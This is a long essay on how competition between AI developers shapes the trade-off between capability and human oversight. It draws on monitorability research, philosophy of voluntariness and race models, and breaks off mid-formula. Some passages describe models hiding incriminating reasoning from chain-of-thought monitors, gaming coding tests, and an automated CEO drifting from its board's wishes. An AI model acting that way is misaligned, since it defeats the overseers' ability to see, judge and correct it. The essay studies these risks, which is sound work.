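# Competitive pressure and the human choice between AI capability and oversight

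## Capability, oversight and the operating point

AI developers can often make a system more useful by reducing oversight, meaning people's ability to see what the system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. An AI agent that writes software works faster if nobody has to approve its steps, and a model might solve more problems if its designers let it reason in a form no person can read. Somebody therefore has to decide how much usefulness to give up for oversight.

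Under one plan, AI systems would take over much of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. They would estimate how much capability each safety measure sacrifices and discard any measure that is worse than another on both capability and oversight. People would then choose among the rest, because how much usefulness to give up for oversight is a question of values. The objection is that if rival developers and their customers reliably favour high capability and low oversight, competition will determine the outcome and leave people no real choice.

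### Machines map, people choose

This division of labour already exists outside AI. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel before a hospital offers it to a patient. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US records and recorded total deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access for each. They could drop any policy that another beat on all three measures. Among the rest, improving one measure meant worsening another, and the researchers left that choice to the policy community. That choice would set one rule for the whole country, so no competitor could win patients with a laxer one, whereas AI developers can lose customers to laxer competitors.

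Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes handing AIs virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, along with strategic decisions. People would keep the "longer-run values-loaded" decisions, such as how Earth should be governed.

Parts of the plan's technical half already work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception and flattery. The agents produced 1,601 training methods at roughly $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour the experimenters paid human researchers. People chose the benchmarks and set a pass mark for capability. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following,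 which, with tests of this size, meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning method for each of the ten faults passed, but all ten lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of that may be noise, but whoever set the pass mark had in effect accepted a loss of around ten points on one capability, whether or not they saw it that way. An experiment that reported the full range of trade-offs between reducing faults and preserving capability, instead of the best method above a pass mark, would be a small-scale version of the plan.

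### Frontiers and slopes

Suppose a company is deciding how to run a coding agent and has four options. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Tasks completed (%) | Harmful actions caught (%) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Occasional spot checks | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| B. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning | 86 | 70 | Yes |
| C. A monitor reads only the agent's actions | 84 | 50 | No: B is better on both |
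| D. A person approves every important step | 60 | 95 | Yes |

Option C is dominated, meaning another option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so nobody has a reason to pick it. The options that are not dominated form the frontier, which economists call the "Pareto frontier". Among these options, doing better on one measure means doing worse on another. The operating point is the option on the frontier at which the company trains, releases or uses its system.

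Nothing in the table picks between A, B and D. One way to force an answer is to add the two columns, with a weight *w* on the second:

score = tasks completed + *w* × harmful actions caught

A is best if *w* is below 0.1, B if it is between 0.1 and 1.04, and D if it is higher. Even if AI systems measured every number in the table perfectly, they couldn't derive *w* from it. People can't always supply *w* either. Wang points to choices in which someone prefers neither option, and still has no preference after one of them is slightly improved. The options can't be equal in value, because then any improvement would have made the person prefer the improved one. A single weight would hide that difficulty.

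Competitive pressure changes which options are viable for a company. Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks of it as the slope of the curve that relates a developer's investment in winning to its chance of winning, with its rivals' investment held fixed. The curve is flat in a lottery, where effort makes no difference, and for a developer too far ahead or behind for a bit more effort to matter. It can be very steep when two developers are nearly level. In the table, choosing B over A gives up 4 points of capability. If each point is worth 0.1 percentage points of market share, the company loses 0.4 percentage points and will hardly notice. If each point is worth 3, it loses 12, even though the frontier is the same.

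Dafoe also suggests using the word "safety" in this argument only for the part of safety that doesn't help a developer win, which is the part in dispute. Competition alone can produce the kind of safety customers will pay for, such as a coding agent that doesn't delete their files.

### A measured frontier

Real frontiers between capability and oversight are harder to find than hypothetical ones. The best-documented example concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text is worth reading. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which can carry results from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text, so a long enough series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through that text at some point. On hard tasks, the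 model therefore has to write down some of its working, and by default people can follow it. Models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. However, a model can write harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its internal activations, and some kinds of training may make the text harder to read or less faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

Monitorability is how well a monitor (usually another AI model) can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it can observe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations of it across 24 environments, using three designs. In the first, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. The second uses problems with only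 a few routes to a solution, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems, and the monitor has to identify the route the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict properties of the output that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model gamed the tests in a coding task.

A monitor's score is its rate of flagging cases that have the property multiplied by its rate of clearing cases that don't. A monitor that flags 90% of the cases with the property and clears 80% of those without it scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero because it clears none.

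To see how monitorability trades against capability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute (the computing power used for initial training on large bodies of data) spanned two orders of magnitude. Each model then went through reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at a range of reasoning efforts, from brief to lengthy, and plotted monitorability against the average pass rate on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. By interpolating between the measured efforts, they could compare models of different sizes at the same capability. They could also identify settings for which another setting did at least as well on both measures and better on one.

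There was reason to expect larger models to be harder to monitor, because they do more computation for each word they write, so more of their reasoning can happen without being written down. A small model that reasons at length could indeed match the capability of a large one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. But the small model costs more to run because it has to write much more.

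A small model reasoning at length can match the capability of a large model reasoning briefly. The small model is then easier to monitor but costs more to run. If the large model reasons for long enough to use as much compute as the small one, it becomes somewhat more capable, but the small model is still easier to monitor. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the small model the monitorability tax, and describes the trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". On that description, the trade resembles the step from A to B in the invented table much more than the step from B to D.

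The study is a limited guide to what a company would pay. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell well off the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests covered the same kinds of task as the training, so the exchange rate could differ on unfamiliar work. The comparison also ignored waiting time. A small model that reasons at length may take longer to answer, and a customer choosing between suppliers may care more about the delay than about the computing bill.

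Developers can leave some oversight until after a model has answered, and limit it to cases that look suspicious. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning it produced in response generally improved monitorability, though the team had tried only a few kinds of question and called the result preliminary.

### What the chart leaves open

Any such chart depends on how its makers measure oversight. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. This differs from measuring how well a monitor predicts, and a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring sometimes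 failed even on tasks that the model could not do without written reasoning, though the experiments used harmless behaviours as stand-ins for dangerous ones. There also seems to be no fixed rate at which capability trades off against oversight. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that the correlation between capability and monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. One small model became more monitorable as it improved at mathematics, while another became less so.

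Research can also move the frontier. Developers often call the extra cost of a safer system the alignment tax, and EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting people to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it. Paying the tax means accepting less capability on the existing frontier. Lowering it pushes the frontier outwards, so developers give up less capability for the same oversight.

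*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a geometric account of why the tax might be large in one case and negligible in another. If a model represents a safety property as a direction in its internal space and its capabilities as a subspace, the tax rate is the squared projection of the direction onto the subspace. For a direction of unit length at angle θ to the subspace, this is cos²θ, so the rate is zero at a right angle and a quarter at 60 degrees. The result assumes that models represent these things linearly, which is a big assumption. If they do, oversight should reduce capability very little when it targets safety properties nearly at right angles to the capabilities people want. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes an experimental approach to the same goal, using a training procedure meant to make reasoning easier to monitor without much loss of capability.

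Research of this kind would shrink the problem, but as long as oversight still reduces capability, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. The objection concerns that decision. Suppose the AI systems are honest, the chart is accurate and the company's leaders would rather run their agent at B, but a rival runs at A. Customers notice that the rival's product finishes more tasks, while the harmful actions that a monitor would have caught may affect other people or may not have happened yet. The company at B loses sales, and with them the money to train its next model, until it either moves to A or stops mattering. Its leaders can foresee this, so they choose A at the start, however many options the chart shows.

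Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that technology only opens the door, and military and economic competition forces people through it. Race models, like the one covered in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, express this idea mathematically. Even Redwood Research, whose plan depends on people keeping the values-loaded decisions, expects that avoiding deference to AIs will become "increasingly uncompetitive". Still, the argument depends on many customers being ready to leave over a few points of capability, and on a rival being willing to reduce oversight to win them.

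### Where the choice comes up

In practice, different people set different parts of the operating point at different times, and competition need not affect every part equally.

Developers first choose what to train. Korbak and colleagues suggest that they weigh monitorability when deciding whether to adopt an architecture that reasons without readable text, or to go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) if the reasoning has become harder to monitor. They also allow that if supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned, developers might reasonably accept slightly lower monitorability.

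When developers decide whether to release a trained model, they take it more or less as it is. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was less monitorable than its predecessor.

Companies decide on internal use separately from release, and usually earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before the company's own staff could use it widely, an initial period of restricted use, and monitoring that pages people who can stop a job. Customers don't see how a company sets oversight for internal use, but that setting may be under the most pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at the leading companies still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Machines already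 do much of the checking below that level. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50.

Pistillo and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies into handing over the remaining decisions too. This pressure grows as AI speeds up the other work, because human review then takes up a larger share of the total time. If a 100-hour project includes 10 hours of human review, dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If AI cuts the other 90 hours to 9, dropping the same 10-hour review saves more than half of the 19 hours left.

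Customers can also choose how much of a model's reasoning they see, within limits that developers set. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic lets a customer's software receive a model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or only a cryptographic signature. OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console but sends software only a signed token. Among these three companies, a customer could run its own monitor on the raw reasoning only with Anthropic.

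## When a choice is only a formality

Critics of the plan say that people's choice of operating point would be nominal: someone would formally make it, but it wouldn't affect what happens. The charge can mean several things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Take a developer that decides to run its coding agent with only occasional spot checks. There are four tests of whether that decision was a formality:

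- Prediction test: could an informed outsider have said in advance what the developer would do?
- Values test: would leaders who cared about other things have chosen differently?
- Survival test: could the developer have chosen differently and stayed in business?
- Difference test: if it had chosen differently, would the world have turned out differently?

The values test and the difference test matter most. The values test is whether leaders' values affect what their company does, and the difference test is whether what the company does affects how things turn out for everyone else. If either effect is missing, the leaders' values don't change the outcome for everyone else. When leaders' values don't affect their own company, the usual reason is that it couldn't survive doing anything else. Predictability is much weaker evidence that a choice is only a formality, because many real choices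 are predictable.

### Predictable choices and futile ones

Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, imagines a strong swimmer who walks past a shallow pond and sees a baby drowning. The swimmer jumps in, as anyone would have predicted. A callous passer-by would have walked on, and the swimmer could have done the same without coming to great harm, though the baby would have died. The choice is predictable because of the swimmer's values, so its predictability can hardly show that those values are irrelevant. A successful forecast suggests that a choice is a formality only if the forecaster didn't need to know what the chooser cares about. Predicting a developer's decision from its market share and its rivals' releases could therefore suggest a formality, but a prediction that relied on the values in the founder's essays would not.

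Now suppose a pharmacist stops selling cigarettes on principle, and the shop next door still sells them. Nobody expected it, a pharmacist with other values would have carried on, and the pharmacy does fine without the income. Smokers go next door and the town smokes as much as before. The choice was free, and as a way to reduce smoking it was useless. (The pharmacist may still care about not being the one who sells them, but that's a different aim.)

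Most cases fall somewhere in between. In the invented example of the coding agent, spot checks caught 30% of harmful actions, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning caught 70%. Suppose two companies split the market evenly, their agents attempt a total of 1,000 harmful actions a year, and both companies rely on spot checks. Then 700 get through. If one company switches to the monitor and keeps all its customers, the number falls to 500. If it loses a fifth of its business to the rival, the number falls to 540, a drop four-fifths as large. If it loses all its business to the rival, the number stays at 700.

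### Situations with one exit

Economists have long used models in which a firm's owners have nothing to decide. Latsis (1972) named the principle behind these models in *Situational determinism in economics*. Mäki, in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, explains that in a "single-exit" situation a firm's circumstances leave it only one option, so its inner workings don't matter and its behaviour is a reaction instead of an action. In perfect competition, the textbook case, many firms sell identical goods and a firm that charges more than the going price sells nothing, so generous and greedy owners will charge the same price.

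Latsis criticised this way of thinking. Using criteria from his teacher, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, he judged it a degenerating research programme because moving from perfect competition to models in which firms sell distinguishable products had produced no new predictions. He preferred an approach that allows for several exits and studies the psychology and organisation of firms to explain which one they take. Mäki thinks a more generous verdict might be fair today, since economists later made good use of models of distinguishable products in explaining trade and growth. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, agrees with critics that Latsis defended his alternative on grounds that Lakatos's method doesn't allow.

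The distinction is useful whoever was right about method. Anyone who calls a market single-exit needs evidence about that market. A few AI developers whose products customers can tell apart are in a very different position from many farmers selling identical wheat.

*Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarises a related argument that Satz and Ferejohn made in 1994. Rational choice theory explains behaviour by assuming that people pursue their goals efficiently, and most philosophers take it to describe what goes on in people's heads. Satz and Ferejohn thought it often works better as a theory about the positions people occupy. If new people take over a position and the behaviour stays the same, the position explains the behaviour. For example, political parties are much easier to predict than individual voters, and peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk.

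This is the values test applied to everyone in a given position. Satz and Ferejohn accept that people have beliefs and desires, but think competition for scarce resources favours people whose psychology suits it, so those who remain behave as if they were maximising. They consider the theory most credible "where human choice is severely constrained", however, and whether a particular market constrains choice that much is a separate question.

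If competitive pressure makes the choice between capability and oversight a formality, the sincerity of AI developers' leaders wouldn't matter much. Suppose a board would dismiss any chief executive who gave up too much capability for oversight. The executives who remained would mostly be people who don't do that, whatever their private reasons. So the values test has to cover both whether a leader with other values would have kept the job and what that leader would have done in it.

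### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed how a market could produce this pattern even if nobody planned anything. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them far-sighted. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there start moving again, although nobody has changed course.

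In another of his examples, which is closer to the AI case, wages rise and every businessman says he doesn't adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and are more likely to survive, so in time the average surviving firm uses less labour. Similarly, every AI developer could refuse to reduce oversight and the industry could still end up with less of it, if the developers that had the least to begin with grew fastest. Each refusal would determine what one company did but have little effect on the industry.

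Still, Alchian's argument allows firms to survive without being the most ruthless. On his account, a firm needs only to make a profit, not the largest possible one, and to do better than its actual rivals. He points out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. The market can also select only from what firms try, so if no rival offers a capable agent with few checks, a developer with many checks won't lose customers to one.

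A company can also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Today's leading AI developers may also have been lucky, so their practices don't show what a developer has to do to survive. Investors can also keep a company going for years while it loses money, in which case its survival depends partly on what they believe about its future.

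### Acceptable alternatives

*Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) sets out the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account of what people might mean when they say they had no choice, since they usually don't mean that only one option existed. On her account, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the chooser makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. Whether an alternative is unacceptable depends on an objective standard, so one that meant losing food or shelter would count. Voluntariness is different from freedom, because a person is free to do anything that nothing prevents her from doing.

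Two characters in Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) show the difference between being free to leave and staying voluntarily. Nobody would stop Daisy leaving her city, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die in the surrounding desert. Wendy can't leave her city because it has an impassable fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there. A developer could be in Wendy's position. Its leaders might be happy to run their agent with few checks, and their choice would then be voluntary, but it would still be a formality in a market where doing anything else would have ruined them.

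Daisy's choice can be non-voluntary even if nobody threatens her. In a hostile review, *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay complains that Olsaretti is not interested in how coercion differs from other kinds of forcing. Olsaretti compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who has to sell his labour at whatever price he can get. If the comparison holds, competition can make a choice non-voluntary without anyone intending it.

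Olsaretti's definition depends on what the chooser believes, so it sometimes gives a different result from the survival test. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she believes his gun is loaded. It's empty, so she could have refused and lived, but she acts non-voluntarily. Another manager, Grace, believes the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. The gun is loaded, and the robber would have shot her if she had refused, yet she acts voluntarily. Leaders who believe that a rival will ruin them if they keep a monitor running may be in Hilda's position. When they say they had no choice, that is good evidence that they believed this, but poor evidence that the rival would have ruined them.

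Colburn also sets a high bar for calling an alternative unacceptable. It has to involve a serious loss that nobody could reasonably expect the chooser to bear. An option doesn't become unacceptable merely because another is so much better that passing it up would be irrational. For a company, insolvency would probably clear the bar, while a smaller share of a growing market wouldn't. (The comparison is loose, since a company has no well-being of its own and executives who resign rarely starve.)

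Colburn adds that a heavy drinker who quits to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because one more drink probably wouldn't be fatal. By the same reasoning, a developer drops a monitor voluntarily if keeping it for one more release would only reduce sales, and it would take years of keeping it to ruin the company.

Colburn holds that moral reasons don't make a choice non-voluntary, so the swimmer's rescue is voluntary. Olsaretti (2008) replied in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that the moral character of the options can also matter. If leaders reduce oversight because they think it would be wrong to let a less careful rival take the lead, they choose voluntarily on Colburn's account, but Olsaretti's reply leaves open the possibility that they don't.

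The philosopher Joseph Raz treated options as a condition of autonomy, which means being partly the author of one's own life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody coerces him, but he can make only trivial decisions. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to whether the range is adequate. If a chart shows a company's leaders fifty options, but the only viable ones are close together at the low-oversight end, the leaders have little control.

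Wall also describes someone who deliberates over several options, picks the one she thinks best, and then learns that it was the only one she had. She got what she wanted but still thinks her choice lacked something significant. Of the philosophers' examples, this one is closest to what critics of the plan have in mind. The person choosing from the chart may also be content with the result.

### Meaningful human control

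Diplomats and lawyers who debate autonomous weapons often say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what that requires. A person in the loop isn't enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions:

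- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts, and would behave differently if these were different.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

They illustrate tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

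Tracking covers part of the values test, because both concern whether behaviour would change if people's reasons did. But a system can track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it serves the commander's purposes. An agent that a developer runs with few checks to win customers could count as under meaningful human control for the same reason, even if any leader in that market would have had to run it that way.

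Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave the prediction test out of both conditions, because they build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have a full causal explanation. The survival test is mostly missing too. They adapt a theory of responsibility that excuses people who act under coercive threats, but they don't require that whoever deploys a system could have survived without deploying it. Neither condition includes the difference test, so a developer's system could meet both even if a rival supplied everything the developer withheld.

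Tracing also requires the chooser to understand the choice, which none of the four tests requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The same could happen if executives chose from a chart of capability against oversight without understanding how AI systems had made it.

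Tracing also affects when to apply the survival test. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for deciding to drink. Likewise, a developer that can't afford a monitor today may have had a choice two years ago, when it took on debts that it could repay only by growing fast. Sometimes responsibility traces back to someone else. In one thought experiment, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain responsible for the threat. There may be no such person behind the pressure on competing developers, because they put it on each other.

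### Evidence for and against

| Test | Evidence that a choice was a formality | Evidence that it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecasts from market position alone are accurate, and knowing the leaders' values doesn't improve them | Developers in similar positions choose differently, in line with their leaders' values |
| Values | Practice stays the same when leaders with other priorities take over | Practice changes with the leaders, and the change lasts under pressure |
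| Survival | Developers that keep costly oversight lose the customers or funding they need to continue | Developers keep costly oversight and lose only some profit or growth |
| Difference | A rival soon supplies what a developer withheld, and most customers move | Nobody fills the gap, or rivals adopt the same restraint |

All of this evidence has to come from cases in which keeping oversight meant giving something up. If a developer gives up almost nothing by keeping a monitor, its choice reveals little about its values, because a developer with quite different values would probably keep the monitor too. Leaders' statements about their values are also weak evidence until the company has sacrificed something to act on those values.

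If no developer has kept an expensive safeguard while a rival went without it, nobody knows whether a company could do so and survive, however confident its executives sound. One failure or success wouldn't settle the survival test either, because luck plays a large part.

The difference test should cover more than the number of customers who leave. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever seemed to work for others, so a developer that did well with strict oversight might change its rivals' practice as well as its own. The test should also cover delay. If a rival takes nine months to release what a developer held back, the developer's decision made a difference for those nine months.

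## The case that competition makes the choice

The argument starts from what customers can see. A software company can give two coding agents the same week of work and count the tasks each one finishes. But in most weeks nothing will go badly wrong with either agent, so the company gives little credit for better supervision.

Customers lost to a more capable rival may also be hard to win back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives three reasons why an early lead in AI tends to persist. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, better in-house models help it build the next one faster, and customers who have built an agent into their work find it hard to switch. The paper adds that some economists expect user data to give a weaker advantage, for instance when a model soon has little left to learn from it.

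The developer doesn't pay for all the harm that weak oversight causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims bear that harm, which economists call an externality because it falls on outsiders rather than the developer. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is thinly spread, slow to arrive or hard to trace to its source.

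All this matters most when rivals are nearly level, which is where Dafoe's curve is steepest. A developer that delays a release for more testing then risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, along with revenue and investors' confidence. Its leaders may also believe that they have to stay near the frontier to influence laws, standards and other developers. That belief gives leaders who care about oversight a reason to give up some of it to stay competitive.

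Some leaders describe their position in roughly these terms. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, as quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The argument predicts such answers, but they are easy to give when nobody is offering the deal.

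Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied the argument to decisions inside companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't let it make most of their decisions start to fall behind, which pushes the remaining companies to automate. In the discussion that followed, he described a board that has put an automated chief executive in charge. At first the board holds regular check-ins to correct it, but these slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to act without them. The machine may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to carry on. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

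Paul Christiano objected that a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is misaligned, so the system needs to be fixed. Critch thought competition would keep pushing boards to accept the drift. Whichever of them is right about the system, the board has knowingly but reluctantly accepted less oversight.

### Two developers and a market of 100

A small game with invented numbers shows how these pressures fit together. Two developers split a market of 100, and each chooses a level of oversight:

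- Low oversight gives a product with capability 100 and a 2% chance of a serious failure.
- High oversight gives capability 95 and a 0.5% chance of failure.

A failure costs the responsible developer 400, so the expected cost is 8 with low oversight and 2 with high oversight. A developer gains *k* points of market share for each point by which it leads in capability.

If both developers choose the same level of oversight, each gets half the market. If they choose differently, the one with low oversight leads by 5 points and takes 5*k* of the other's share. A developer that switches from high to low therefore gains 5*k* in share and adds 6 to its expected cost, whatever its rival does. It does better with low oversight if 5*k* is more than 6, that is, if *k* is above 1.2.

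The table shows what a developer ends up with when *k* is 2.

| | Rival chooses high | Rival chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses high | 48 | 38 |
| Developer chooses low | 52 | 42 |

Low oversight is better in both columns, so both developers choose it and get 42 each. If both had chosen high, they would have had 48. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The extra capability wins neither of them anything, because two products at 100 split the market exactly as two products at 95 would. (If better products made the whole market grow, the developers would get something for their trouble, and the result would look less wasteful.)

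The 400 is only the developer's share of the cost of a failure. If a failure also costs other people 1,600, the table stays the same, because developers don't pay that amount. But if they had to pay the full 2,000, low oversight would add 30 to their expected costs instead of 6, and they would gain from it only if *k* were above 6. So when *k* is between 1.2 and 6, developers choose low oversight only because other people bear most of the harm.

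There can be an externality between the developers too. Suppose a failure at either company costs both of them 400, and the chance of a failure is the sum of their two chances. A developer that switches to low oversight still adds only 6 to its own expected cost, so the threshold stays at 1.2, but it now also adds 6 to its rival's expected cost. Each developer gets 34 if both choose low oversight and 46 if both choose high.

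So far, the example has assumed that the developers' leaders care only about money. Leaders who cared enough about oversight could accept 38 instead of 42. Now suppose a developer needs at least 40 to train a competitive next model. A lone cautious developer, with 38, drops out, while one that matches its rival's low oversight gets 42 and continues. Cautious leaders can still choose high oversight, but not for long. After a few rounds, only low-oversight developers would be left, whatever values the industry started with. This is Alchian's account of selection among firms, with a definite threshold for survival. Two cautious developers could survive on 48 each until one of them lowered its oversight or a less cautious rival entered the market.

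A lone cautious developer falls below the survival line of 40 only when *k* is above 1.6. Between 1.2 and 1.6, low oversight is more profitable, but a developer can reject it and survive. The case that competition makes the choice is therefore much stronger when *k* is above 1.6, but the value of *k* can't be determined from the game.

### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the best performance builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e*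 is enmity, and a team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) solve a model of a race between two teams that know each other's capability. The leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full safety, a lead of 0.45 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90% chance. The team behind is willing to cut safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing, so the leader has to cut enough of its own safety to stay in front. The smaller its lead, the more it has to cut.

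Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them could each increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that when enmity was high and teams' capabilities varied widely, the race was safest if no team knew even its own capability, and most dangerous if every team knew all the teams' capabilities.

Emery and colleagues traced that second part to an extreme assumption, that the best performer always wins, however small its lead. They added a setting for decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a team's chance of winning (*k* plays the same role in the two-developer game). In the original model, decisiveness is infinite. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, sharing information about rivals made the race more dangerous only when decisiveness was above about 6. In less decisive races, teams that learn they are far apart stop cutting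 corners, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. As decisiveness approaches zero, no team takes any risk.

The original model also assumed that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Relaxing that assumption made the race more dangerous. When every team's AI can cause a disaster, each team can rely partly on the others' safety efforts, and the losers are often weaker teams that cut safety the most.

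Trager and Emery-Xu later worked with Bova, Stafford and Dafoe to study what happens when safety research makes safety cheaper. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a web version of their model of the safety-performance trade-off, warns that such research may not be enough to make AI safe. Because of risk compensation, developers may spend part of their savings on more performance, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

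Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for how much of a safety gain is lost when racing labs speed up. In his main scenario, three labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance would fall to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains, so such research is still well worth having.

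### Races that nobody wants to win

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts more of the total to speed and raises the risk of disaster.

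They also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm outside the race would suffer the catastrophe too, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the firm that wins the race has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 150, and otherwise gains 100. Winning is then worth −25 on average. A firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead expects to lose 75. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50, so it joins.

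Gan separates the forces behind a race more finely, by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. The benefit of the month is the amount by which it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. In his main scenario, labs acting as one would accept the delay if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting their profits a month later. A racing lab demands far more:

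required reduction = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

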